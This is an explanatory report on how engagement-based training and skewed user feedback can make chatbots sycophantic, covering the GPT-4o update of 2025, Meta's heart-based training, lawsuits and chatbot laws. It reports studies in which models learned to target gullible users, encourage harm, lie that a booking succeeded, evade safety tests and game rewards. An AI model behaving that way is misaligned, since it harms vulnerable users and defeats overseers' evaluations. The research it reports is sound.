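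The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. These numbers are rough because the researchers judged feelings from lists of positive and negative words, so they could have counted a sarcastic complaint as praise. They also found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the figures don't measure how ChatGPT's users feel in general.

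The people who welcomed the chatbot's validation often had low self-esteem, past trauma or little support from others. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. But they count warmth and encouragement as sycophancy, and a chatbot can offer both without agreeing with a user's false belief.

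People who dislike flattery often respond in ways that don't show up in a company's ratings. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions and similar ways to make ChatGPT more critical. Other users learned to skip the compliments, moved to a competitor such as Grok, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Skipping a compliment doesn't register as a thumbs-down, and users who have moved to Grok no longer rate ChatGPT. If people who enjoy flattery stay and keep rating, the ratings will make flattery look more popular than it is. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and the opposite could happen if annoyed users click thumbs-down often enough before they adapt.

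Differences in who rates and in what they approve of can reinforce each other. Suppose that the 98% of users whom the invented chatbot does not harm approve of 80% of frank answers and 70% of flattering ones. The harmed 2% approve of 50% of frank answers and 95% of flattering ones. The average rating then depends on how much weight the harmed users have:

| How much harmed users count | Approval of frank answers | Approval of flattering answers |
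|---|---|---|
| 2%, if every user counts once | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| 16.9%, if everyone rates the same share of messages | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| 29%, if harmed users rate twice as often per message | 71.3% | 77.2% |

Frank answers win easily when each user counts once. They barely win when users are weighted by how much they use the chatbot, because the harmed users use it more. If the harmed users also rate more often, frank answers lose, even though the other 98% of users still prefer them.

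## What happens when a model is trained on these signals?

An analyst who suspects that a few heavy users have skewed an average can discount it, but training does not correct for the skew. It makes the chatbot more likely to give whichever answers score well, and this affects all users, including those who never rate anything.

### From choices to scores

Suppose the company in the invented example shows its users pairs of answers to personal questions and asks which they prefer. In each pair, one answer validates what the user already thinks and the other corrects it. Ordinary users choose the validating answer 45% of the time, while the 2% of users whom the chatbot harms choose it 90% of the time.

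If the reward model cannot tell the two groups apart, it can learn only p, the overall share of choices that go to the validating answer. The formula that turns scores into choices also works backwards, and gives the validating answer's lead over the corrective one:

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

A negative gap means that the corrective answer scores higher. The sign depends on how much of the data the harmed users supply:

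| How the company counts choices | Choices from harmed users | Validating answer's share | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user counts once | 2% | 45.9% | −0.16 |
| Everyone gives the same number of choices per message | 16.9% | 52.6% | +0.11 |
| Harmed users give twice as many choices per message | 29% | 58.0% | +0.32 |

The validating answer wins as soon as harmed users supply more than a ninth of the choices. Nobody's opinion differs between the rows.

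A gap of 0.32 is small, but training can magnify its effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard method, in which developers reward high scores but penalise the model for straying from its starting behaviour. For a choice between two kinds of answer, the ideal result of that training is:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

β measures how hard the developers push for a high score. Suppose the model at first gives each kind of answer half the time. With β = 1, it ends up validating users 58% of the time, which matches their choices. With β = 5, it validates them 84% of the time. If the company had counted each user once, training with β = 5 would have cut validation to 31%.

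The starting model also matters. A model that validates users only 1% of the time would reach about 5% under the same training, because there is little of that behaviour to amplify.

Training on preferences does not always increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several replies to those questions and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose with the number of replies. On the other questions, the same procedure reduced sycophancy, so training on most of these questions would favour correcting the user.

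The researchers also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, since they are likely to share the misconception. They have not tested this, but if it is true, ordinary users' choices are a riskier training signal than those of paid raters who judge answers to other people's questions.

### How the effect could feed on itself

The distortion can grow if the new version also changes who stays. Suppose that each month 980 ordinary users join, along with 20 whom the chatbot will harm, and 80% of each group stay from one month to the next. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, each group settles at b/(1 − ν) users, where b is the number who join each month and ν is the fraction who stay. That gives 4,900 ordinary users and 100 harmed ones, so harmed users make up 2% of the total, as in the example.

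The company now trains on users' choices and releases a more validating version. Suppose 90% of harmed users and 75% of ordinary users stay with this version each month. The groups settle at 200 harmed users and 3,920 ordinary users. Each harmed user still makes 20 choices for every one an ordinary user makes, so harmed users now supply 51% of the choices instead of 29%. The validating answer's share rises from 58% to 68% and its lead from 0.32 to 0.74, so the next version will validate people even more.

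The company would notice this if it counted users, because their number falls by 18%, from 5,000 to 4,120. But the total number of messages stays almost the same, because the 100 additional heavy users send about as many as the 980 lost light users did.

Harmed users choose the validating answer 90% of the time, so its overall share of choices can never exceed 90%. The process depends on the assumption that validation keeps harmed users from leaving. If they left faster than before, their influence would shrink with each round.

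### When the model can tell users apart

So far the reward model has averaged over all users. But reward models usually score an answer together with the conversation before it, which may reveal what kind of person is asking. If the reward model in the example could distinguish harmed users from ordinary ones, it would learn a gap of −0.20 for ordinary users and +2.20 for harmed users. With β = 5, the chatbot would then validate ordinary users 27% of the time and harmed users practically always.

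Counting each user once would not prevent this, because the reward model here learns a separate preference for each group. The change affects only how much each group contributes to an average. That average could even look reassuring, since the chatbot would have become franker with 98% of its users.

An early experiment found that training can produce this pattern. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They called a user "gameable" if harmful behaviour could win that user's approval. For example, a user who wants an excuse to drink might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that supplies one.

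The researchers first made all users gameable and tried four situations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A chatbot acting as a life coach encouraged drug use and violence, and one answering political questions agreed with extreme views. A booking assistant told users their trip was booked when its booking tool had failed. A fourth chatbot left out the drawbacks when people asked whether to try something harmful.

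The researchers then mixed gameable users with others in the life-coach setting. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

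Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the model trained with 2% gameable users. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data barely reduced the harm but improved the test scores. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant then learned to talk people out of their trips instead of lying about them, which is harder to catch.

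The researchers told the simulated users what to reward, so the users' preferences were an assumption of the experiment. The results show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group with such preferences, but not that 2% of real users have them or that a real chatbot could identify those users as easily as the model in the experiment could from written notes.

The training method may also have helped harmful replies spread. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) points out that each round drew on 160 conversations and kept only the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated. An unlikely harmful reply could therefore enter the training data if it pleased one user. The paper's own method compares several replies to the same message, so it mostly reinforces behaviour the model already produces fairly often.

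Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 open models with this method on simulated users, half of them gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable users than the others. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the life-coach setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). The researchers attribute the reversal partly to the role the instructions gave the model and partly to whether it had to infer from a user's writing what would please them. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading chatbots, so neither trend reliably predicts how those chatbots would behave.

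Their results also give some reason for hope, because some replies earned high ratings from gameable users without encouraging anything harmful. The larger models found more of these replies in the life-coach setting. The simulated users rated tone and personal attention as well as agreement, so the models could learn to please them harmlessly.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when a model cannot identify which users want validation. They trained versions of a small open model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied only the share of these validation-seekers, from 0% to 50%. They then gave each version 1,000 disputes from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. In half of the disputes, the community had judged the poster to be at fault.

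The model became more likely to side with posters, whether or not they were at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training raised the rate at which it endorsed posters who were at fault by 3 to 4 points. With no validation-seekers, that rate was roughly a third, about the same as before training. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not, but it applied a lower standard for telling people they were in the right.

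Asking for honesty made little difference. The model's endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. So people who want candour can get less of it because other users wanted reassurance.

When the model had access to users' wishes during training, it instead endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. Zhang and colleagues thus produced both outcomes from the running example, the shift for everyone and the targeting of one group, by changing only whether the model had access to those wishes.

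If these results carried over to the invented chatbot, raising the harmed users' share of the data from 2% to 29% would increase its rate of endorsing people at fault by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. This estimate extrapolates a long way from simulated users and a small model. Real chatbots probably fall between the two cases, because few people say they want reassurance, but a long conversation or a memory of earlier ones contains many clues that they do.

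### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

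Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful by testing their intelligence and safety. In the A/B test that followed, users preferred the responses of a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a test for sycophancy, although its own guidelines discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The company had to choose between the team's impressions and favourable numbers, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

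OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

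Restoring the earlier version, GG, did not remove the problem entirely. GG dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The first warning signs had also come before HH, in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

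OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. User preferences may have shaped GPT-4o well beyond this update. An extract from the *Wall Street Journal*'s *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning.

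The episode shows that user feedback can reward sycophancy strongly enough to change a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but not that harmed users drove the result. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters say who gave the thumbs-up ratings, or whether the people who returned more often were vulnerable. In the running example, validation wins 58% of choices because a small group counts heavily, but it would also win 58% if every user preferred it slightly. Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people recruited for a study rated sycophantic advice more highly, make the second explanation plausible. OpenAI could test this explanation by counting each user once and checking whether HH would still have won.

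It is also unclear why the people in the A/B test liked a version that so many users then complained about. People may enjoy flattery in one answer but tire of it after three days. The complaints may also have come from a vocal minority, in which case most users were content with HH even after its release. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and that it will test new versions for sycophancy.

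### Training on hearts and continued conversations

Meta has published more detail than OpenAI about how training on live reactions changes a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took its training signal from the heart emojis that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI assistant. About one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, and hearts are concentrated in areas such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them at a higher rate on their first day were more likely to be active a week later.

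They trained a reward model to predict hearts and then trained three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside helpfulness and safety. An A/B test with at least a million prompts per version showed how users reacted:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
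| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means 1.28 hearts per 1,000 replies instead of 1. To get it, Meta also made the tone of all the other replies more cheerful. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also tended to give refusals lower scores, even when they were appropriate, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them.

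The goodbyes are reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye over and over for no reason. This hack works against engagement, so training on approval does not always produce a chatbot that keeps people talking. A later paper, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), describes a reward model meant to make such hacks easier to spot. It predicts several user behaviours over several periods of time, so that developers can see which behaviour is responsible.

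Another team at Meta decided against training directly on user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, and after the public launch, seven of eight new versions did so in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in "breadth", which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in "depth", which is how much people used them if they used them at all.

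Light users leaving probably doesn't explain most of the gain in depth. Depth is an average over active users, so it could rise just because light users left, but breadth includes everyone in the test and generally rose too. Both figures are averages, so they don't show whether a small group of very heavy users accounts for much of the increase. A week is also too short to show whether people were better off.

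The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict what users would do, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They found these predictions unsuitable for direct optimisation for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model learns to favour long answers over questions.
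- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, attract different proportions of positive and negative ratings, so the model can learn to score the topic instead of the reply.
- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already was before the reply.

Meta therefore used the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help select examples for training. Other researchers have also found user signals unreliable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) extracted feedback from what people wrote in two public collections of conversations. Training on the content of that feedback improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

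The twelfth version of Meta's model shows what can happen when training optimizes too strongly for a reward model's preferences. The reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. When Meta released it to a test group, breadth of use hardly changed and depth of use fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a preference above 65% as a warning. That check would flag this version, which people used less, but not necessarily one that increased use by harming some people.

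Paid annotators avoid the distortions that come from departures and heavy use. But Meta asked them which reply was more engaging, not which was better for the user. Users also influenced which conversations the training covered. When the team looked for difficult cases by selecting conversations with low-scoring replies, role-play and romance appeared four times as often as they should have, so the team switched to another method. In a separate test, training on conversations with the latest version increased depth by 10.6% compared with training on conversations with older versions. Fresh user data evidently makes this kind of training better at raising engagement, whether or not the extra engagement is good for people.

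Some companies now repeat the cycle quickly. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has described a process that turns users' reactions into a new version of its model in about five hours. In an A/B test, programmers kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether a programmer keeps an edit is a better sign of quality than a heart reaction, because bad code usually causes problems soon. Even so, according to a summary on daily.dev, the model learned to avoid bad scores by making faulty requests to its software tools, and to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions.

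Programmers can discover a broken edit within minutes, but someone who is slowly losing touch with friends may not notice for months. If a company retrained a companion chatbot every five hours, it could release more than 140 versions in the first month while the person was drifting away from friends, each trained on the reactions of someone who still seemed satisfied.

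## Can harm be limited in other ways if users stay?

Even if people keep using a chatbot that harms them, somebody else may notice the harm and make the company change what it does. These possible checks differ in how fast they work, which harms they can reveal and whose evidence they need.

| Check | Typical speed | Harms it can reveal | Whose evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unharmed users complain or switch | Days | Behaviour that annoys many people | Users who notice and dislike it |
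| Novelty fades | Weeks to months | None, though it shortens exposure | Nobody's |
| Reputation rewards healthier products | Months to years | Harm that shows in how users are doing | Friends, reviewers and other customers |
| Families and journalists speak up | Months | Deaths, breakdowns and ruined relationships | Relatives, survivors and chat logs |
| Courts impose costs | Usually years | Serious injuries that someone can trace to a chatbot | Plaintiffs and company records |
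| Regulators act | Months to years | Whatever they require companies to measure | Companies, complainants and researchers |

### Complaints and boredom

The most promising check is the reaction of the large majority of users who come to no harm. In the invented example, a company that counted its users would see that its more validating version had driven away 980 ordinary ones. This check can work very quickly. OpenAI decided within three days to withdraw its April 2025 update, because the update flattered everyone, including people who wanted an honest opinion.

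But unharmed users can't object to behaviour they don't see, and they won't see it if a chatbot treats only a few other users badly, as Williams and colleagues' model did. Unharmed users may also like the behaviour that hurts others, in which case their ratings and return visits make the problem worse.

Boredom can limit harm even if nobody notices the harm. The warmer chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost most of their lead in engagement within a month. In the invented example, 80% of harmed users stay from one month to the next, so they stay for five months on average (1 ÷ 0.2). If only half stayed each month, the average would fall to two months. But the chatbot would still harm 20 new people every month, and two months can be long enough for a user to become deluded, as the accountant Eugene Torres did within weeks.

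### Would competition reward healthier chatbots?

Kaj Sotala's 2023 post *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* argued that intimate relationships with chatbots could be good for people. The post disclosed that Sotala worked for a company that made coaching chatbots, mainly for short conversations about work. When a reader objected in the discussion on the forum LessWrong that companies would profit most from keeping users hooked, Sotala replied with an argument about markets.

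Sotala's main point was that people can easily switch chatbots. Leaving Facebook is hard because its value comes from the other people who use it (a network effect), but a chatbot works just as well if none of your friends use it. Sotala compared chatbots to computer games, where players who dislike one game choose another. Games designed to maximise engagement make money but have not taken over the market.

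Sotala also thought that people generally know what is bad for them and mainly struggle to change their habits. A supportive chatbot could help, since users can tell it that they are spending too much time talking to it. If a company built a manipulative chatbot and people found out, many would move to a more wholesome competitor.

Sotala argued that social status would strengthen this effect, because people can usually tell who is mentally healthy and they admire what healthy people do. Healthy people would tend to choose wholesome chatbots, which would also make their users better off, so wholesome chatbots would gain prestige. Sotala accepted that some people would get hooked on manipulative chatbots, but expected their share of the population to shrink.

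The reader who had objected was not persuaded. Healthier alternatives to Facebook start with less money and fewer features, and lotteries survive despite years of criticism. People stuck in a bad habit often feel ashamed and avoid thinking about it, which keeps them stuck. Another reader compared chatbots to food. Healthy and unhealthy food both sell well, which suggests that competition can produce a good chatbot without removing the bad ones.

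A selection effect also weakens the argument about status. If healthy people prefer a certain chatbot, its users will look healthy even if it does nothing for them, so a useless or mildly harmful product could gain a good reputation. Switching is harder than the comparison with games implies, because someone attached to one companion may not accept another as a substitute.

In 2025, Sotala returned to the discussion and wrote that reading about thousands of enthusiastic reviews of GPT-4o's sycophantic phase had made him more pessimistic. Sycophantic chatbots seemed to him more like communities built on false beliefs, whose members sincerely think the community is good for them. Disapproval from outsiders has little effect on such groups. He still thought Facebook was the wrong comparison, because its users disliked it and stayed anyway. The market argument had assumed that people would recognise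 a bad chatbot, which is also the first condition for harm to limit itself by driving users away.

### What happened after OpenAI withdrew its update

ChatGPT is a fair test of these checks because it has competitors and outspoken users. Complaints in April 2025 led OpenAI to withdraw the most conspicuously flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but a subtler problem remained for more than three months. OpenAI went back to the March version, which its chief executive also considered too sycophantic, and GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, throughout that spring and summer, some people returned to ChatGPT for many hours every day, "with devastating consequences".

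GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found it much improved in simulated crises, but it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These gaps are serious because compulsive use and harms that build up slowly are the least likely to be limited by users leaving.

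Many users said that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but reversed that decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Complaints, which Hirschman called voice, therefore restored the riskier model even faster than they had removed the April update. People attached to GPT-4o had a strong reason to write to OpenAI, whereas someone who avoided a delusion because of GPT-5 would probably never know it.

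Competition pushed in the same direction. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he also said the new, safer version was not connecting with users. That month Sam Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be a friend again. Customers can now choose a friendlier personality. This is not what one would expect from Sotala's original argument. Still, OpenAI did not make GPT-4o the default again.

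A protest against a model's retirement is, on its own, weak evidence of dependence. Some people saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as a symptom of the harm, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the model had catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement. But users protest the loss of other models too. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would retire GPT-5.6, fans called the news painful and said that the replacement was worse, as Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*. People who protest may simply have lost a tool they liked. Some of GPT-4o's supporters told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their creative work to another model.

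OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Its announcement did not mention harm. OpenAI said it could retire the model because it had improved the personality of its newer models and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that means 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, it is about 800,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who had the choice, because only paying customers could select it.

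*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users tried to recreate the model in the week before its removal. The easy switching that was supposed to protect users can also lead them back to a riskier product. Supporters were still campaigning for GPT-4o in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news article. One of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it without the company. If OpenAI did that, no complaint, lawsuit or policy change could get the model withdrawn.

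The withdrawal is still not quite complete, because developers have been able to keep using GPT-4o in their own products through OpenAI's programming interface. The earliest version was due to shut down there on 23 October 2026. OpenAI has scheduled the main remaining versions to shut down on 14 January 2027, about 21 months after the update that first drew wide attention to the model's sycophancy.

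### Families and journalists

People outside OpenAI found many of the serious cases first. In early 2025 the company's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Reporters at the *New York Times* later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. But reporters can only find people who come forward, or whose relatives do, so their count is a poor measure of how common such crises are.

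Even close families can miss the harm. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. His father had believed ChatGPT was safe and suspected a problem only after his son's death. Investigators examined the boy's devices, but the family said it received no information for three months. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about philosophy, but no court has tested that claim yet.

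An adult who lives alone may have nobody to notice a change, and the chatbot may be part of the reason. Relatives also have little to report when the harm is gradual. A newspaper might cover a man who left his job because of a delusion, but probably not one who sees his friends half as often as he did two years ago.

People harmed by a chatbot's users are better placed to object, since they have no attachment to it. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge kept his account blocked and told OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers. Her lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months, while the court acted in less than one business day. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned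 of the situation.

### The lawsuits over deaths and delusions

Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that appears as success in its engagement metrics, and can force it to hand over records that outsiders would not otherwise see. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In February 2026 a California court combined the early stages of twelve cases against the company, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By December there were 33. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information about how to harm themselves.

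Some plaintiffs are former or current users themselves. *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists a case brought by Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery. People who recover from a delusion can describe harm they could not recognise while it was happening, though perhaps months too late to protect anyone else.

Whether lawsuits can limit harm depends largely on whether a chatbot is legally a product. Under strict product liability, a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not careless. Courts have usually treated software as a service, which strict liability does not cover, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families suing it reply that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are design defects. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear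 whether courts will extend strict liability to language models.

The families have one encouraging precedent. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over her son's death, and the company argued that its chatbot was a service. The court treated Character.AI as a product because Garcia's complaint concerned harms from its alleged design defects (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). The court was ruling on whether the case could go ahead and did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, so no jury decided that question in her case.

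Other suits concern violence against people who had not used the chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts accept such defences too readily, companies may have less reason to look for danger in their logs, because what they find could count against them. A rule that also held companies responsible for what they should have known would reduce this problem.

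A lawsuit may change a product long before any verdict. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and it later added alerts for parents whose children show signs of planning to harm themselves. The lawsuit probably contributed to these changes, but reporters were also putting pressure on the company at the time. Courts are a poor check on milder harms, because a plaintiff has to show that the chatbot caused a particular injury, and few lawyers would take a case over a slight increase in loneliness.

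### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general can act for people who do not know they have been harmed. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to let independent auditors test models and publish the results without needing approval, and to tell users directly if a chatbot had exposed them to such outputs. Audits would warn companies of problems even if users stayed, and the notices would tell users about exposure they might never discover themselves. But the letter itself had no legal force, and a company can notify only the users whose conversations it has correctly flagged.

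Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and those of eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The main accusation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. The states also cite the products' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. Heavy use, which counts in a product's favour in an A/B test, could become evidence against the company in these cases.

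A state that alleges deception can rely partly on what a company said and knew, which may be easier to prove than what happened in one user's mind. But most of the examples in the complaints involve physical danger, such as suicide, violence and bad medical advice, which are again harms that other people can witness.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, especially to children. The agency can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry could reveal warnings that a company saw and ignored. It would reveal much less about a company that never checked on the users who left or those who stayed,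 because the company would have no records of how they fared.

### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers companion systems that remember earlier conversations and hold a continuing personal dialogue. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

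The crisis procedure requires the company to look for one kind of harm even if nobody complains or leaves. The reminders are meant to help users notice a problem themselves, but many users would rarely see the later ones. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour at a time, five times a day, would never reach the three-hour mark. Others already know the information in the reminder, as did the companion users Eom and colleagues interviewed.

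California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know are minors, every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will create a public record that does not depend on users leaving, but a rising number could mean more distress, better detection or more users.

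Earlier drafts of the California law came closer to addressing harm that increases use. They would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, which encourage people to return. They would also have required companies to report how often a chatbot brought up suicide first. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the law.

Other governments have regulated particular uses. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, and Utah requires chatbots that offer mental health support to disclose that they are not human. Such rules do little for people who confide in a general chatbot that isn't marketed as a therapist. Italy's data protection authority acted under existing privacy law, without waiting for a verdict. In February 2023 it ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to emotionally vulnerable people.

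China's internet regulator has proposed the most direct substitute for the warning that departing users would provide. Its draft rules of December 2025 would require companies that offer humanlike chatbots to assess how dependent users have become and to intervene if they show signs of addiction. Companies would then have to consider that some of their most loyal customers may be being harmed. They would also have to monitor people's emotions closely, and could easily mistake an enthusiastic user for an addicted one.

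## Can statistical methods correct the data?

A company required to report how dependent its users had become would probably start with its own records, which give heavy users more weight than light ones and former users almost none. Researchers in medicine and film recommendation have faced both problems for years, and some of their corrections take only a few lines of code.

The invented chatbot is a good test of these remedies because the correct result is clear. Suppose it has 1,000 users. The 980 ordinary users make 10 choices each and pick the validating answer in 4,410 of their 9,800 choices. The 20 harmed users make 200 choices each and pick it in 3,600 of their 4,000. The validating answer therefore gets 58% of all choices, but only 45.9% if every user counts equally.

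| Correction | What the analyst has to know | Validating answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 58.0% |
| At most 50 choices per user | Which choices come from the same person | 49.2% |
| One random choice per user | Which choices come from the same person | 45.9% |
| Weight of one over the user's number of choices | Which choices come from the same person | 45.9% |
| Inverse-probability weights | Each person's chance of being in the data | 45.9% |

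### Counting each person once

The simplest correction is to pick one choice at random from each user. It works only if the analyst can tell users apart, which WildChat's shared internet addresses make difficult. It also discards 12,800 of the 13,800 choices, so the result would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points through chance alone.

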